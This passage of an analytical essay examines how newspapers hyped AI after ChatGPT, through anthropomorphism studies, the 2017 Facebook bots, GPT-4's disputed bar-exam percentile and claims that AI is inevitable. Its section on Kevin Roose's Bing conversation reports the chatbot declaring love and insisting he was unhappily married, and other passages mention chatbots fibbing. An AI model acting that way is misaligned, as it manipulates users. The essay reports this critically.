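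Pedersen, for example, found anthropomorphism in only one of the 11 articles from The Economist. Yet two articles in that set seem to match the definition. In the chart article, chatbots breathe down collars and "often fib", and in the title of Harari's essay, AI hacks the operating system of civilisation. A second coder might well have found more hype than Pedersen did.

She also has no comparison corpus, meaning a second set of texts to measure the first against, so readers can't tell whether 33% is a lot of job-loss talk for articles that mention both a new technology and education. The same newspapers' coverage of online courses a decade earlier, or of AI in the year before ChatGPT, would give some idea. The figures show that the themes were present in the coverage, but without a comparison they don't show that the launch brought them there.

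Pedersen counts opinion together with reporting. She illustrates the four themes with ten articles. Five are opinion columns, commentary, editorials or guest essays, including Harari's, and a sixth recommends The Economist's own podcast. These six belong in a study of what the press published, because readers see them under the newspaper's name, but they are poor evidence of how its reporters write. Quotations make the news reports hard to interpret too. When a Globe and Mail reporter quotes Sam Altman calling for global regulation, any exaggeration is Altman's, and the newspaper may only be recording it accurately.

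The search terms are broad. "Learn" would match "machine learning" if the search included parts of words, "paper" matches any mention of a scientific paper, and "class" appears in many contexts. Sixty per cent of the articles passed the filter, and some may have had little to do with education. Pedersen acknowledges that some of her quotations represent hype in general.

The largest gap is between the articles and her conclusion that students adopted generative AI through emotional appeals. The 55 newspaper articles cannot show what students read or why they opened an account; that would take evidence about the students themselves. The first half of her study also suggests another explanation, since it describes how quickly ChatGPT produces essays and how much time it saves. Students could have seen those benefits without reading news coverage.

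### Six articles from 2024

*Marginalization and Naturalization in Western Press Discourse on Artificial Intelligence* (Atatfa, 2026) applied van Dijk's approach to a much smaller sample of three articles from The New York Times and three from The Guardian. Atatfa asked whether the press plays down job losses and presents AI's advance as natural, and examined the headlines, the choice of people quoted and three sentences from each article. In those 18 sentences, Atatfa counted instances of five types of rhetorical move, such as warnings and negative wording, and found eight in The New York Times and 14 in The Guardian. Hyperbole occurred only twice in each newspaper.

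Atatfa concludes that The New York Times frames AI as an inevitable change to which people must adapt, that The Guardian stresses safeguards, and that workers' views are missing from both. This is a lot to conclude from six articles. Atatfa describes them as the first three consecutive articles in each newspaper to contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in 2024, but the New York Times articles date from April, May and December, and the newspaper printed far more than three articles about AI that year. Several of the six have little to do with employment, including one about chatbot companions and another about an international treaty, so the absence of workers' views is not surprising.

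Atatfa also makes a mistake that CDA is meant to catch, by attributing companies' actions to the technology. The New York Times wrote that OpenAI, Google and Meta had "cut corners" to obtain data, but Atatfa reads the sentence as presenting AI as "an illegal entity" that cuts corners.

### The cherry-picking objection and the corpus reply

Critics have long complained that CDA scholars pick the evidence that suits them. According to Breeze, the linguist Henry Widdowson accused them of using whatever concept was at hand, looking for a few features such as passives, and ignoring the rest of the text, which might contradict their reading. Widdowson could quote Roger Fowler, one of the field's founders, who wrote that he and his colleagues got "a very high mileage" from a few ideas borrowed from linguistics.

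Stubbs (1997), in *Whorf's Children*, made similar criticisms from a more sympathetic position. He objected that analysts often worked on short fragments without explaining how they had chosen them or whether they were typical. Fairclough, for example, had claimed that public language was becoming less formal but gave no figures for earlier and later periods. Stubbs also found the reasoning circular. If a researcher infers people's beliefs from their language, the researcher cannot also use that language as proof that it shaped those beliefs.

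Jef Verschueren, another critic whom Breeze discusses, argued that CDA takes texts out of the setting in which people read them. Someone who has followed a story for weeks may know who is responsible even if one report leaves it out. The same applies to the example of the snatching machines, because readers of The Economist know who hires and fires. A passive sentence also doesn't have to conceal anything. In a 1972 experiment, Olson and Filby found that people understood passive sentences faster than active ones when they were already thinking of the event from the point of view of the person or thing acted on. A writer whose subject is jobs may therefore put jobs first to make the sentence easier to understand.

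It is also unclear how hidden meanings would reach readers. If it takes a trained analyst to find them, ordinary readers may not absorb them. Perhaps people pick up a repeated pattern without noticing it, but only research on readers could establish that.

The critics' arguments also have weaknesses. Breeze observes that Widdowson never showed scientifically that analysts chose their evidence at random, and that close reading may be the only way to study a small body of texts, such as one politician's speeches. In *Widdowsons book analysed*, Beaugrande complains that Widdowson should have produced a method that does what he faults others for not doing.

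Many CDA scholars have since accepted part of the criticism and combined close reading with corpus linguistics, in which software searches large collections of texts. Fairclough did so himself in a study of the language of Britain's "new Labour", published in 2000. A corpus-assisted study of the snatching machines might go like this:

1. Collect every article from the chosen newspapers that mentions ChatGPT, without selecting for tone.
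2. Have software list each sentence in which jobs disappear, along with the words around it.
3. Sort the sentences by who or what takes the jobs away.
4. Do the same for an older set of articles, such as reports on factory robots.
5. Read typical and untypical examples closely, in their full context.

Suppose the search finds 120 sentences about job losses. Of these, 72 (60%) present AI as taking the jobs, 18 present employers as doing so, and 30 name no one. The finding doesn't depend on a single quotation picked by the analyst. If 60% of the older sentences presented robots as taking the jobs, newspapers were already using this wording, and it has little to do with hype about ChatGPT. If the older figure was 20%, the wording has changed, and the analyst can look for the reason through close reading.

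Counting still requires the analyst to decide which verbs to search for, and whether to group a sentence that quotes Altman with one in which the reporter makes the claim. Analysts also have trouble using software to detect missing voices, such as a trade unionist whom nobody interviewed. Even a large corpus of articles contains no information about how readers interpreted them.

Atatfa summarises a corpus-assisted study of AI and jobs by Al Ahmad and colleagues (2025), who examined BBC interviews on YouTube. They focused on modality, which covers words such as "may" and "must" that show how certain or necessary speakers think something is. They found that the speakers used these words strategically to balance optimism with caution. This picture is much calmer than Pedersen's, but the difference may not be due to the method. The BBC has a duty to be impartial, and its interviewers might be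 expected to press an enthusiast about the risks.

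## Claims that the machine is superior to people

Pedersen's case rests partly on superiority appeals, which try to impress or frighten the reader by presenting an AI system as better than people. These appeals are hard to judge because writers often combine a test result, a judgement and a feeling in the same few lines.

The Ringer (2023) published a good example on 21 February 2023, in its introduction to a podcast interview with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. The passage has four parts, and each needs different evidence:

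| Part | Wording in The Ringer | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A measured score | Chatbots can "score a 147 on an IQ test" | A test that others can repeat |
| A comparison with people | "That's the 99.9th percentile" | Results from a suitable group of people |
| A human trait | "They're also liars" | Evidence of an intention to deceive |
| An invited emotion | "almost like the discovery of an alien intelligence" | Facts that make awe reasonable, though none can prove it right |

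Even if a test score is valid, the claims based on it can be wrong. The writer may compare the score with those of the wrong group of people, and no IQ result shows that software intends to deceive anyone. The Ringer also mentions that chatbots recommend books that don't exist, so the passage is not simply an advertisement. Researchers can usually judge only which emotion the wording invites, so whether the writer wanted to impress readers is a guess.

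### Why one claim can raise both hope and fear

Suppose a newspaper reports that Quill, the imaginary chatbot for tenants, writes better letters than most housing lawyers. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may be delighted, and a young housing lawyer may be alarmed. Both believe the same claim about Quill and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose.

Elon Musk expressed both admiration and alarm in a December 2022 tweet, which Bareis quotes: "ChatGPT is scary good. We are not far from dangerously strong AI." Bareis argues that hype needs emotion because people who feel impressed or threatened pass the message on. New Lines Magazine similarly described AI hype and panic as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

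The appeal to fear implies that the machine is superior, because the machine has to be very capable before it can be frightening. Some warnings don't imply this, such as when a journalist warns that Quill invents laws, which is a danger that comes from its weakness.

### Human traits in news about AI

Anthropomorphic language can make a capable program sound like a rival to people. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that such language helps produce the misperceptions that hype depends on.

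Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, found a way to measure how human a sentence makes a system sound. They hid the word for the system, such as "model" or "algorithm", and had a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is the natural logarithm of a ratio:

A = ln (probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun)

If "he" and "she" together have a probability of 0.3 and "it" has 0.1, the ratio is 3 and the score is about 1.1. A score of zero means the sentence suits a person and a thing equally well. The average score in a random sample of the researchers' sentences was −3.28, so in a typical sentence "it" was about 27 times as probable as "he" and "she" together.

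Cheng and colleagues scored how much 13,719 news headlines, with their opening lines, and the abstracts of research papers described AI in human terms. The headlines scored higher, even when compared only with the papers that the news articles cited. The research papers' scores rose over time, but the researchers found no significant rise in the headlines' scores between 2007 and 2023, so journalists were already describing AI this way long before ChatGPT.

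A high score does not prove exaggeration. In one high-scoring example from the news, the writer says that large language models "don't actually think". The writer denies the human trait, but the sentence could still be about a person.

For *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) had people read 49 whole articles from BBC News, The New York Times and The Register, published in May and June 2023. They separated explicit anthropomorphism, such as "the model understands", from ambiguous terms such as "learnt", which specialists read as a metaphor. They found at least one of the two kinds of language in 43 articles (88%) and explicit anthropomorphism in 23 (47%).

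The share of anthropomorphic sentences is much lower than those figures. Of 756 sentences that made a claim, 55 (7.3%) were explicitly anthropomorphic and 130 (17.2%) were ambiguous. Even a long article needs only one such sentence to be counted in the 88%. Shardlow and colleagues also counted "writes" as explicit, and it is hard to describe a chatbot without that verb. Pedersen, who looked for a theme rather than single words, found anthropomorphism in only six of 55 articles.

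Some of the human wording in coverage of generative AI comes from the product itself. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that turned people's statements back into questions, and users responded with surprisingly intimate confessions. ChatGPT's designers gave it a chat window and the word "I". In a New York Times report that FlowingData excerpts, a computer science professor objects to ChatGPT apologising when it refused a request, and proposes a message explaining that OpenAI designed the system not to answer such requests. A reporter who writes that ChatGPT "apologised" is quoting the software accurately but also repeating its maker's design choice.

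### Facebook's bots in 2017

Five years before ChatGPT, Facebook researchers trained two bots, Alice and Bob, to bargain over a set of items. The bots first imitated human negotiations, then practised on each other, with rewards for good deals. Nothing rewarded them for keeping to ordinary English, and their messages drifted away from it. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduces some of the output, mostly repetitions of the phrase in the title.

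The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they stopped the run and required normal English. Many newspapers reported something more dramatic. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) quotes The Sun, which asked "Are machines taking over?", and an Australian television programme that referred to an "artificial intelligence emergency".

*Media Representation of Artificial Intelligence* (Pacheco, 2024) examined 17 English-language stories about the bots from June to September 2017. The Atlantic covered the research the day after its release in June, but 53% of the stories appeared on 31 July and 1 August. The headlines used terms such as "creepy", "kill" and "pulls plug". Pacheco found that 36% of the stories had a sensational headline but a balanced or accurate article.

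That last figure amounts to about six stories, and Pacheco's example is debatable. The BBC headline *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story* puts "creepy Facebook AI" in quotation marks, and the article discusses how other outlets covered the story. Pacheco, who criticises journalists for weak technical knowledge, also calls the 2017 system a GPT model, but OpenAI introduced the first GPT in 2018.

The press corrected itself quickly. McKay (2017) rejected the story on 31 July, one of the two busiest days of coverage, in the Gizmodo article *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*. The Register followed a day later and called Alice and Bob "a pair of dumb bots".

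The alarmed stories also left out the evidence that would have best supported them. Facebook's researchers had compared their best bot with human negotiators and reported that it performed as well. The frightening headlines were instead based on a fault that made the bots useless for talking to people.

### Bareis's four building blocks

Bareis studied how companies, technology figures and journalists together built up the excitement about chatbots between November 2022 and August 2024. The material came from three places:

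- the websites of six chatbots, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI, WatsonX and Le Chat, including older versions from the Internet Archive
- blog posts, tweets and other statements by 17 prominent technology figures, among them Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates
- 86 articles from The New York Times

Bareis found four "building blocks" of hype in this material. They make different claims for the machine:

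| Building block | Example | Superiority it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic ignorance, or chatbots as sources of knowledge | "Ask me anything" on ChatGPT's start page | The chatbot knows more than any person |
| The weird and eerie | Microsoft's Bing chatbot declares its love for a journalist | It has a will of its own and can manipulate people |
| The battle | A New York Times headline about an "A.I. Arms Race" | Mostly that of one company over another |
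| Crossing the line of the normal | An open letter about minds that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us" | It may surpass humanity altogether |

Bareis points out that early ChatGPT could not look anything up, so an invitation to ask it anything promised too much, and says the companies failed to make these limits clear. That criticism is too harsh on OpenAI's launch post, which warned of plausible but wrong answers. Bareis also writes that a language model's output is "always fictional", but a program that predicts words can still produce true statements.

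Bareis finds that The New York Times used the battle metaphor more than the chief executives did, so journalists seem to have added drama of their own. Google's Sundar Pichai told the newspaper that he sometimes got concerned when people used the word "race", though the head of a company that regulators are watching has good reason to avoid it.

The fourth block combines predictions of doom with promises of salvation. Altman, for example, said that AI's benefits could be "so unbelievably good that it's hard for me to even imagine". Such statements go well beyond what any test of an existing chatbot measures, so readers have no test score to check them against.

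The study is interpretive. Bareis reads the texts for metaphors, motifs and stories but does not report how often they appear, so the battle metaphor could appear in 70 of the 86 articles or in seven. The way Bareis selected articles also favours the findings. Three searches produced 866 results, with some duplicates, and Bareis kept articles that dealt especially with what chatbots could do, so talk of impressive abilities was bound to be common. Bareis concludes, fairly cautiously, that "some" of the newspaper's coverage was sensationalist and tried to entertain more than to inform.

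### Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing

Bareis's main example of the uncanny is Roose's 14 February 2023 conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's new Bing. Roose (2023) described it two days later in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, and The New York Times published the transcript. According to Fortune (2023), the newspaper also put the story on its front page.

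Roose first asked about the chatbot's name and rules, then brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot's answer included the sentence "I'm just a chat mode." Roose then asked it to try to tap into its shadow self and be "as unfiltered as possible". Its next answer began with a reminder that this was only an experiment, described what it would feel "if" it had a shadow self, and then gave a long list of wishes, including "I want to be alive".

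The Times used those words as the headline for the transcript but dropped the "if", which Roose's column kept. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares the chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre, who accepts whatever a partner proposes. This comparison explains the shadow-self passage well, but less obviously explains what came later, when the chatbot declared its love for Roose, insisted that he was unhappily married, and kept returning to the subject while he tried to change it. When he asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave him sensible advice and then declared its love again.

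Roose included most of the caveats a critic could want. He wrote that he had pushed the system, that most people would use it for simpler things, that it was not sentient, and that it might have been drawing on science fiction. He also quoted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who thought the conversation's length might have contributed to the odd replies. Yet the column ends with Roose's "foreboding feeling that A.I. had crossed a threshold", which readers may well remember better than the caveats.

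Roose compares Bing to a moody teenager trapped in a search engine. His column reports no measured score and does not claim that Bing did anything better than a person. It affects readers by attributing a human trait and emotion to Bing, and by raising the fear that such systems will learn to manipulate people. The strange output was still newsworthy because Microsoft was preparing to release the product widely, and the full transcript let readers see which questions had led to that output.

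### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. American lawyers must normally pass a bar exam to practise. Most states that use the Uniform Bar Exam require at least 270 points out of 400, and GPT-4 got 297 or 298, depending on the source.

The result came from the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito and two colleagues at Casetext, a legal AI company. LawNext (2023) reported that Casetext had just launched an assistant built on GPT-4, so the company had an interest in a good result. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) dealt mainly with the score. The March 2023 draft gave GPT-4's percentile, near the 90th, only in a footnote.

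News outlets put the footnote's percentile figure in their headlines. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* stayed close to the researchers' wording, while Forbes wrote that GPT-4 "Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar". Universities were no more careful. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, put the model in the 90th percentile, but a very similar release from Bucerius Law School put it in the top 15%.

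Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the 90th percentile to a chart of results from Illinois in February 2019. The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam publishes no percentiles, so any ranking is an estimate. But February is a poor month to choose, because many of the candidates have already failed in July. In February 2021, for instance, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups as well:

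| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile on the whole exam among those who passed, but the results section puts it at the 45th. The 45th fits the other data. Out of 100 first-time candidates, about 31 score below the pass mark of 270 and 62 score below GPT-4. So 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%, score below GPT-4. The 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300.

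These estimates also have weaknesses, because Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and that first-timers' scores vary about as much as those of all July candidates. Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism when it first circulated. They told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that the 90th percentile was conservative, because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic. Those reasons do not address the objection about repeat candidates.

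The essay score is the least certain part. Katz and colleagues marked the essays without the official rubric or examiner training, and at first they knew which essays came from GPT-4. They later had other lawyers mark blinded samples, who gave the same marks or higher. If the essays deserved nine points fewer, GPT-4 would still have passed, but the essays' percentile among first-timers would fall from the 42nd to the 24th.

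The multiple-choice result held up much better. When Martínez repeated the test, the model got 75.6% of answers right, against 75.7% in the original. The wording of the prompt made some difference, as the model scored 70.9% with a bare instruction and 79.5% with a detailed one that included sample answers.

*Artificial Intelligence and Law* published Martínez's article on 30 March 2024, a year after the first headlines. Tech Brew (2024) compared the new estimates with OpenAI's claim, and Live Science put the correction in its headline, *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. Someone who saw only that headline might have concluded that GPT-4 had failed the exam.

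### Performance and method

A machine that outperforms people at a task does not necessarily do it the way they do. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, has said that the computer won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which no grandmaster does. Bareis cites Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford for the argument that the idea of machines outperforming people is more persuasive because the machines are opaque. When people can't see how a machine reached a result, they more readily credit it with a superior mind.

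One reply is that people often care about the result, not the method. A tenant needs a letter that works, whether or not Quill understands the law. Katz took this view of the bar exam. In Wilkins's *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*, he says that he doesn't "really care about the bar exam, per se" and that what matters is that the model does some of lawyers' tasks "marginally better".

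This is a good reply as long as the test resembles the task. When it doesn't, how a candidate reached the score matters, because people use exams to predict what the candidate will do elsewhere. A person who does well on the bar exam has probably learned to read a case and write an argument, but the same inference is risky for a machine that reached the score differently. GPT-4 was trained on so much text that Martínez compares its exam to an open-book one. It beat most successful candidates on multiple choice but only about one in seven on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work. On an American school exam in English literature, it reached only the 8th to 22nd percentile. Later models are far stronger, but that does not justify what people inferred from GPT-4's scores in 2023.

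A statement of superiority can be a plain report if the measurement is sound, the comparison group is suitable and the writer claims no more than the test covered. "Deep Blue beat Kasparov" qualifies, even if it impresses or frightens the reader. So does "GPT-4 answered more multiple-choice questions correctly than most first-time candidates", if the writer makes clear that the ranking is an estimate. "GPT-4 beats 90% of lawyers" does not qualify, because the comparison was with bar exam candidates, many of whom had already failed the exam once.

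## Claims that the spread of AI is inevitable

Pedersen's case relies on inevitability claims as well as superiority appeals. Inevitability claims present a technology's spread as beyond anyone's control. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025), a paper about people who reject such claims, describes the future these claims present as "a destiny which cannot be avoided". People use them to argue for adopting AI now or preparing for developments that are still speculative. None of Pedersen's four themes is about inevitability, so her counts don't show how common the claims were in The Globe and Mail or The Economist.

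### Forecasts, threats, assumptions and reports

A newspaper can suggest in at least four ways that readers will have to live with a technology. In stories about Quill, the imaginary chatbot for tenants, they might look like this:

| Form | Example | Who decides, according to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Within five years, most tenants will complain to their landlords through a chatbot. | Nobody in particular |
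| Threat | Tenants who don't learn to use Quill will fall behind those who do. | Each tenant, under pressure |
| Unstated assumption | How should the courts prepare for the age of Quill? | Nobody, as the matter is already settled |
| Report of market power | The city's housing office has a contract with Quill's maker and now accepts complaints only through Quill. | The office and the company |

A Guardian headline of 7 May 2023 read "Rise of artificial intelligence is inevitable but should not be feared", a view the newspaper attributed to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist. Using "rise" as a noun lets the headline leave out the people who build AI, buy it or order staff to use it. *‘Father of AI’ says tech fears misplaced* (2023) does quote Schmidhuber's reason, which is that countries have different goals, so "they are not going to participate in some sort of moratorium". Readers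 can dispute this. For example, governments with conflicting interests agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Schmidhuber was talking about the international race to build stronger systems. Even if nobody can stop that race, a school can still keep chatbots out of its exams. The meaning of "inevitable" often shifts between different claims: that companies will keep developing AI, that many people will use it, that a particular workplace has to adopt it, or that it will transform society. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

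In September 2025, CNBC reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer had said companies slow to embrace AI would "get left behind". This threat implies that companies can refuse AI, but it makes refusing look risky. It may also be true, since a law firm whose rivals use AI to draft contracts at half the price will probably lose clients. Countries can face the same pressure, and *AI hype through an African lens* (2026) examines how online news in Africa presents AI as an economic and technological imperative.

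Assumptions are harder to notice because the writer argues about something else, such as how the courts should prepare. Some writers state the assumption only briefly. Fast Company used the headline "AI is inevitable, but it is not magic", and the Law Gazette called the AI revolution "inevitable" before saying that the challenge was to embrace it ethically. Both mention inevitability first and then turn to the point that is open to discussion. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* cites these headlines, along with those from The Guardian and CNBC, so they are examples collected by opponents of the idea, not a representative sample of the press.

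Tense and metaphor can also make the spread of AI seem inevitable. "AI is transforming the office" implies that a change already under way will be completed. Calling AI development a race suggests that its course is fixed and only the winner is undecided, while calling it a wave suggests that it will arrive whether or not people agree to it. An article in The Conversation (2026) argues that such metaphors create a false sense of inevitability, which weakens regulation and accountability. But people who use these metaphors don't always argue that AI is unstoppable. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, called his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* and used much of it to argue for containing the technology.

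A news story about market power may describe just as little choice for the reader, but it names somebody who could have acted differently. A tenant cannot avoid Quill if the housing office accepts nothing else, though the city council could cancel the contract. *(Un)stable Diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024) quotes David Widder and Mar Hicks, who suspect that the purpose of AI hype may be to make a profit and "entrench infrastructure dependencies" before critics catch up. If they are right, AI becomes hard to avoid because companies made it so, and a good news story would explain how they did it and whether anyone can still undo it.

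### Technological determinism and discursive closure

Many inevitability claims rest on technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic, outside society's control, and then determines how society changes. Scholars of science and technology had rejected this idea long before one of them, Sally Wyatt, wrote the 2008 chapter *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism*. She thought the idea deserved study because employers, politicians and journalists went on using it.

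Wyatt separated several kinds of determinism. An employer who says that new software leaves no choice but to cut jobs is using determinism as a justification. A historian may use it as a method, starting with a society's tools because they limited what people could do. A critic may use it to judge, warning that technical systems have grown too large for democratic control. The critic and the employer may describe technology in similar words, but the critic wants people to regain control, while the employer wants them to accept the job cuts.

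The Cosmos Institute calls an extreme version of the employer's argument "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Technocalvinists believe that technological development is preordained, "leaving you blameless for your actions". Unlike ordinary determinists, who treat technology as a central cause of change, they treat it as the only cause that matters.

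In a newsletter essay, Clancy sets out arguments for and against the view that technology follows a fixed course. Inventors mostly combine existing parts, so the number of possible technologies is enormous, and they have explored only some of them, rather haphazardly. A technology that gains an early lead, often by accident, tends to attract more users and investment. If history ran again, people might therefore end up with different technologies. But perhaps only a few of the possible technologies are useful, in which case inventors who started in different places would arrive at similar ones.

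Chatbots provide some support both for the view that AI's spread is inevitable and for the view that it depends on companies' choices. Rivals released their own chatbots within months of ChatGPT, which suggests that some company would have released a popular one fairly soon even if OpenAI had not. But OpenAI's executives chose to release ChatGPT when they did and to make it free. Someone who thinks chatbots were bound to appear can still hold OpenAI responsible for how and when it released its own.

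Determinism can also be used to end a discussion. The communication scholar Stanley Deetz used the term "discursive closure" for talk that keeps a possible disagreement from coming into the open. In 2004, Paul Leonardi and Michele Jackson applied the idea to the merger of two American telecommunications companies, US West and Qwest. They argued that people described the merger as something technology required, which hid how uncertain the outcome had been and made managers' decisions look necessary.

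Suppose a city council is debating whether to buy the chatbot Quill, and the local newspaper writes that chatbots are coming to housing offices everywhere. A councillor who opposes the purchase now seems to be voting against something that will happen anyway. The councillor can still object, but the objection sounds beside the point, and the council moves on to which chatbot to buy.

McKelvey and colleagues think that public discussion of AI generally uses four frames: hype, scandal, inevitability and silence, by which they mean that some aspects of AI seem too uncontroversial to report. When editors presume that everyone agrees, they print no dissent, and their coverage can then treat the spread of AI as inevitable without saying so. This is plausible but hard to test, since an objection may be missing either because debate was closed off or because few people held it.

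### Magalhães and Smit's study of three newspapers

*Less Hype, More Drama*, a 2025 article by João Magalhães and Rik Smit in the journal Digital Journalism, examined coverage of AI in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. According to a summary from the University of Manchester, Magalhães's university, coverage in all three newspapers showed fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but often also tension and uncertainty about where AI was heading.

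The newspapers repeatedly treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as unsettled, a pattern Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability". For example, an article might take for granted that AI will change schools, then describe a fight between teachers, ministers and companies over what the change should be. Readers learn about the political struggle but may not learn that some of those involved want no AI in schools at all.

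To describe this kind of coverage, the two researchers propose the term "mediated technological drama". It builds on an older idea from the anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger, who argued in 1992 that conflicts over technology resemble a drama with three processes. Quill could go through all of them:

1. **Regularisation.** The company and the housing office make Quill the only way to complain, and explain that this is simply modern and efficient. The arrangement also happens to suit landlords, because Quill rejects complaints that don't fit its categories.
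2. **Adjustment.** Tenants find ways around the system. They learn which words get a complaint accepted and pass them on to their neighbours.
3. **Reconstitution.** A tenants' union builds a rival service on the opposite principle, with a person who reads every complaint.

Pfaffenberger's drama has no fixed ending, because people who dislike a technology can change what it does and means. Scholars have also used the idea to study AI policy in Britain and Canada, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing Go. Magalhães and Smit extend it to the press, describing journalists as both reporting the drama and becoming actors in it. Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing fits this description well, since he took part in the exchange he reported.

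Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change were common in all three newspapers. In Fortune, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reported Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI was more dangerous than climate change, under a headline that added "It's not at all clear what you should do". Both comparisons suit open-ended inevitability, because nuclear weapons and climate change are already here and governments can still limit them. The nuclear comparison also leaves some room for refusal, since South Africa built nuclear weapons and then gave them up.

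The University of Manchester's summary does not give the number of articles or the method used to select and analyse them, so it is hard to tell how often "recurring" means. Only the last ten of the 40 months covered came after ChatGPT's launch. Newspapers wrote far more about AI in those ten months, so most of the articles may date from then, but the summary does not separate coverage before and after the launch.

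Other research partly supports this. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) reviews the study together with one of the German press by Lammar, Horst and Müller, who found that even detailed reports of AI in a particular place ended up supporting a general story of inevitability and transformation. That could happen without any journalist arguing that AI is inevitable. A reader who sees one accurate story about a hospital's scan-reading software, another about a farm and a third about a bank may conclude that AI is arriving everywhere.

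Lewis and colleagues summarise the three-newspaper study a little differently from the university, writing that the newspapers did not fundamentally question the assumption that AI "will invariably change society". This is weaker than the claim that AI will spread whatever anyone decides, because a person can expect AI to change society and still believe that voters will decide where to allow it. If the newspapers assumed only that AI would bring change, their assumption was fairly safe.

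Ranieri, in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 104 articles from Folha de S.Paulo and another leading Brazilian newspaper, O Globo, and found the coverage superficial, with little diversity of opinion or encouragement of debate. Magalhães and Smit, by contrast, saw power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens in the coverage they studied. The two studies may have sampled different articles, but a newspaper can also report many disputes among powerful people while offering a narrow range of opinions about the technology.

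Fearful coverage can still present the spread of AI as inevitable. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news about AI emphasises caution more than innovation or collaboration, in keeping with the region's generally more negative news. Some cautious stories warn about the effects of AI while assuming that it will spread. A report on a campaign to stop AI development is also cautious, but readers learn from it that some people think they can stop it. A count of cautious stories could support or weaken the charge that the press treated AI as inevitable only if it separated these two kinds.

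### Whether inevitability claims serve the companies

Magalhães draws a political conclusion from the study: by presenting AI as inevitable, he says, journalists have ended up serving the interests of the large technology companies. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The press presents AI's arrival as settled.
2. Readers and officials therefore stop considering refusal.
3. This benefits the companies that sell AI.

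The press might answer that it was right to predict AI's spread. ChatGPT reached about a tenth of the world's adults, and competition gives AI companies reasons to keep developing AI and their customers reasons to keep adopting it. By mid-2023, journalists also had usage figures and several major product launches to support the prediction.

The forecasts may have been partly self-fulfilling, if companies that expected their rivals to adopt AI hurried to adopt it too. But even a correct forecast does not determine what any one institution should do. The same adoption figure means that about nine in ten adults had not taken up ChatGPT.

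Newspapers also reported a good deal of resistance to AI, and readers of these stories could hardly think that everyone had accepted it. They covered the ban in New York City's schools and Italy's decision to block ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. In September 2023 a Los Angeles Times column called the Hollywood writers' strike the first workplace battle between humans and AI, and said the humans had won. The Washington Post later wrote about small towns fighting data centres. Two of the three newspapers that Magalhães and Smit studied sued OpenAI themselves. The New York Times did so in December 2023, in a case that *Journalism and AI* discusses, and Folha de S.Paulo did so in 2025.

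However, several of these conflicts ended with AI in use under new conditions. New York's schools lifted their ban within months, and Italy restored access to ChatGPT after about four weeks. The Hollywood writers won limits on how studios may use AI, but not a ban. News unions similarly bargain for transparency, guidelines and protection against automation, according to research by Ananny and Karr that Lewis and colleagues cite. McKelvey and colleagues worry that creative workers who describe machine learning as theft may narrow their demands to payment for training data.

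These outcomes could have arisen because people had come to see AI's arrival as settled and only its terms as negotiable, or because they had considered refusing AI and preferred a compromise. The news stories alone cannot show which happened.

Readers do not have to believe news coverage that assumes the spread of AI is inevitable. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* sorts actual cases of defiance into the four kinds in its title. It cites a historian's essay on saying no to generative AI and reports of people who build traps for the programs that collect training data. These people have heard the same claims as everyone else and rejected them. They are unusually committed, though, and it is harder for employees to refuse a chatbot their manager requires than to disbelieve a headline.

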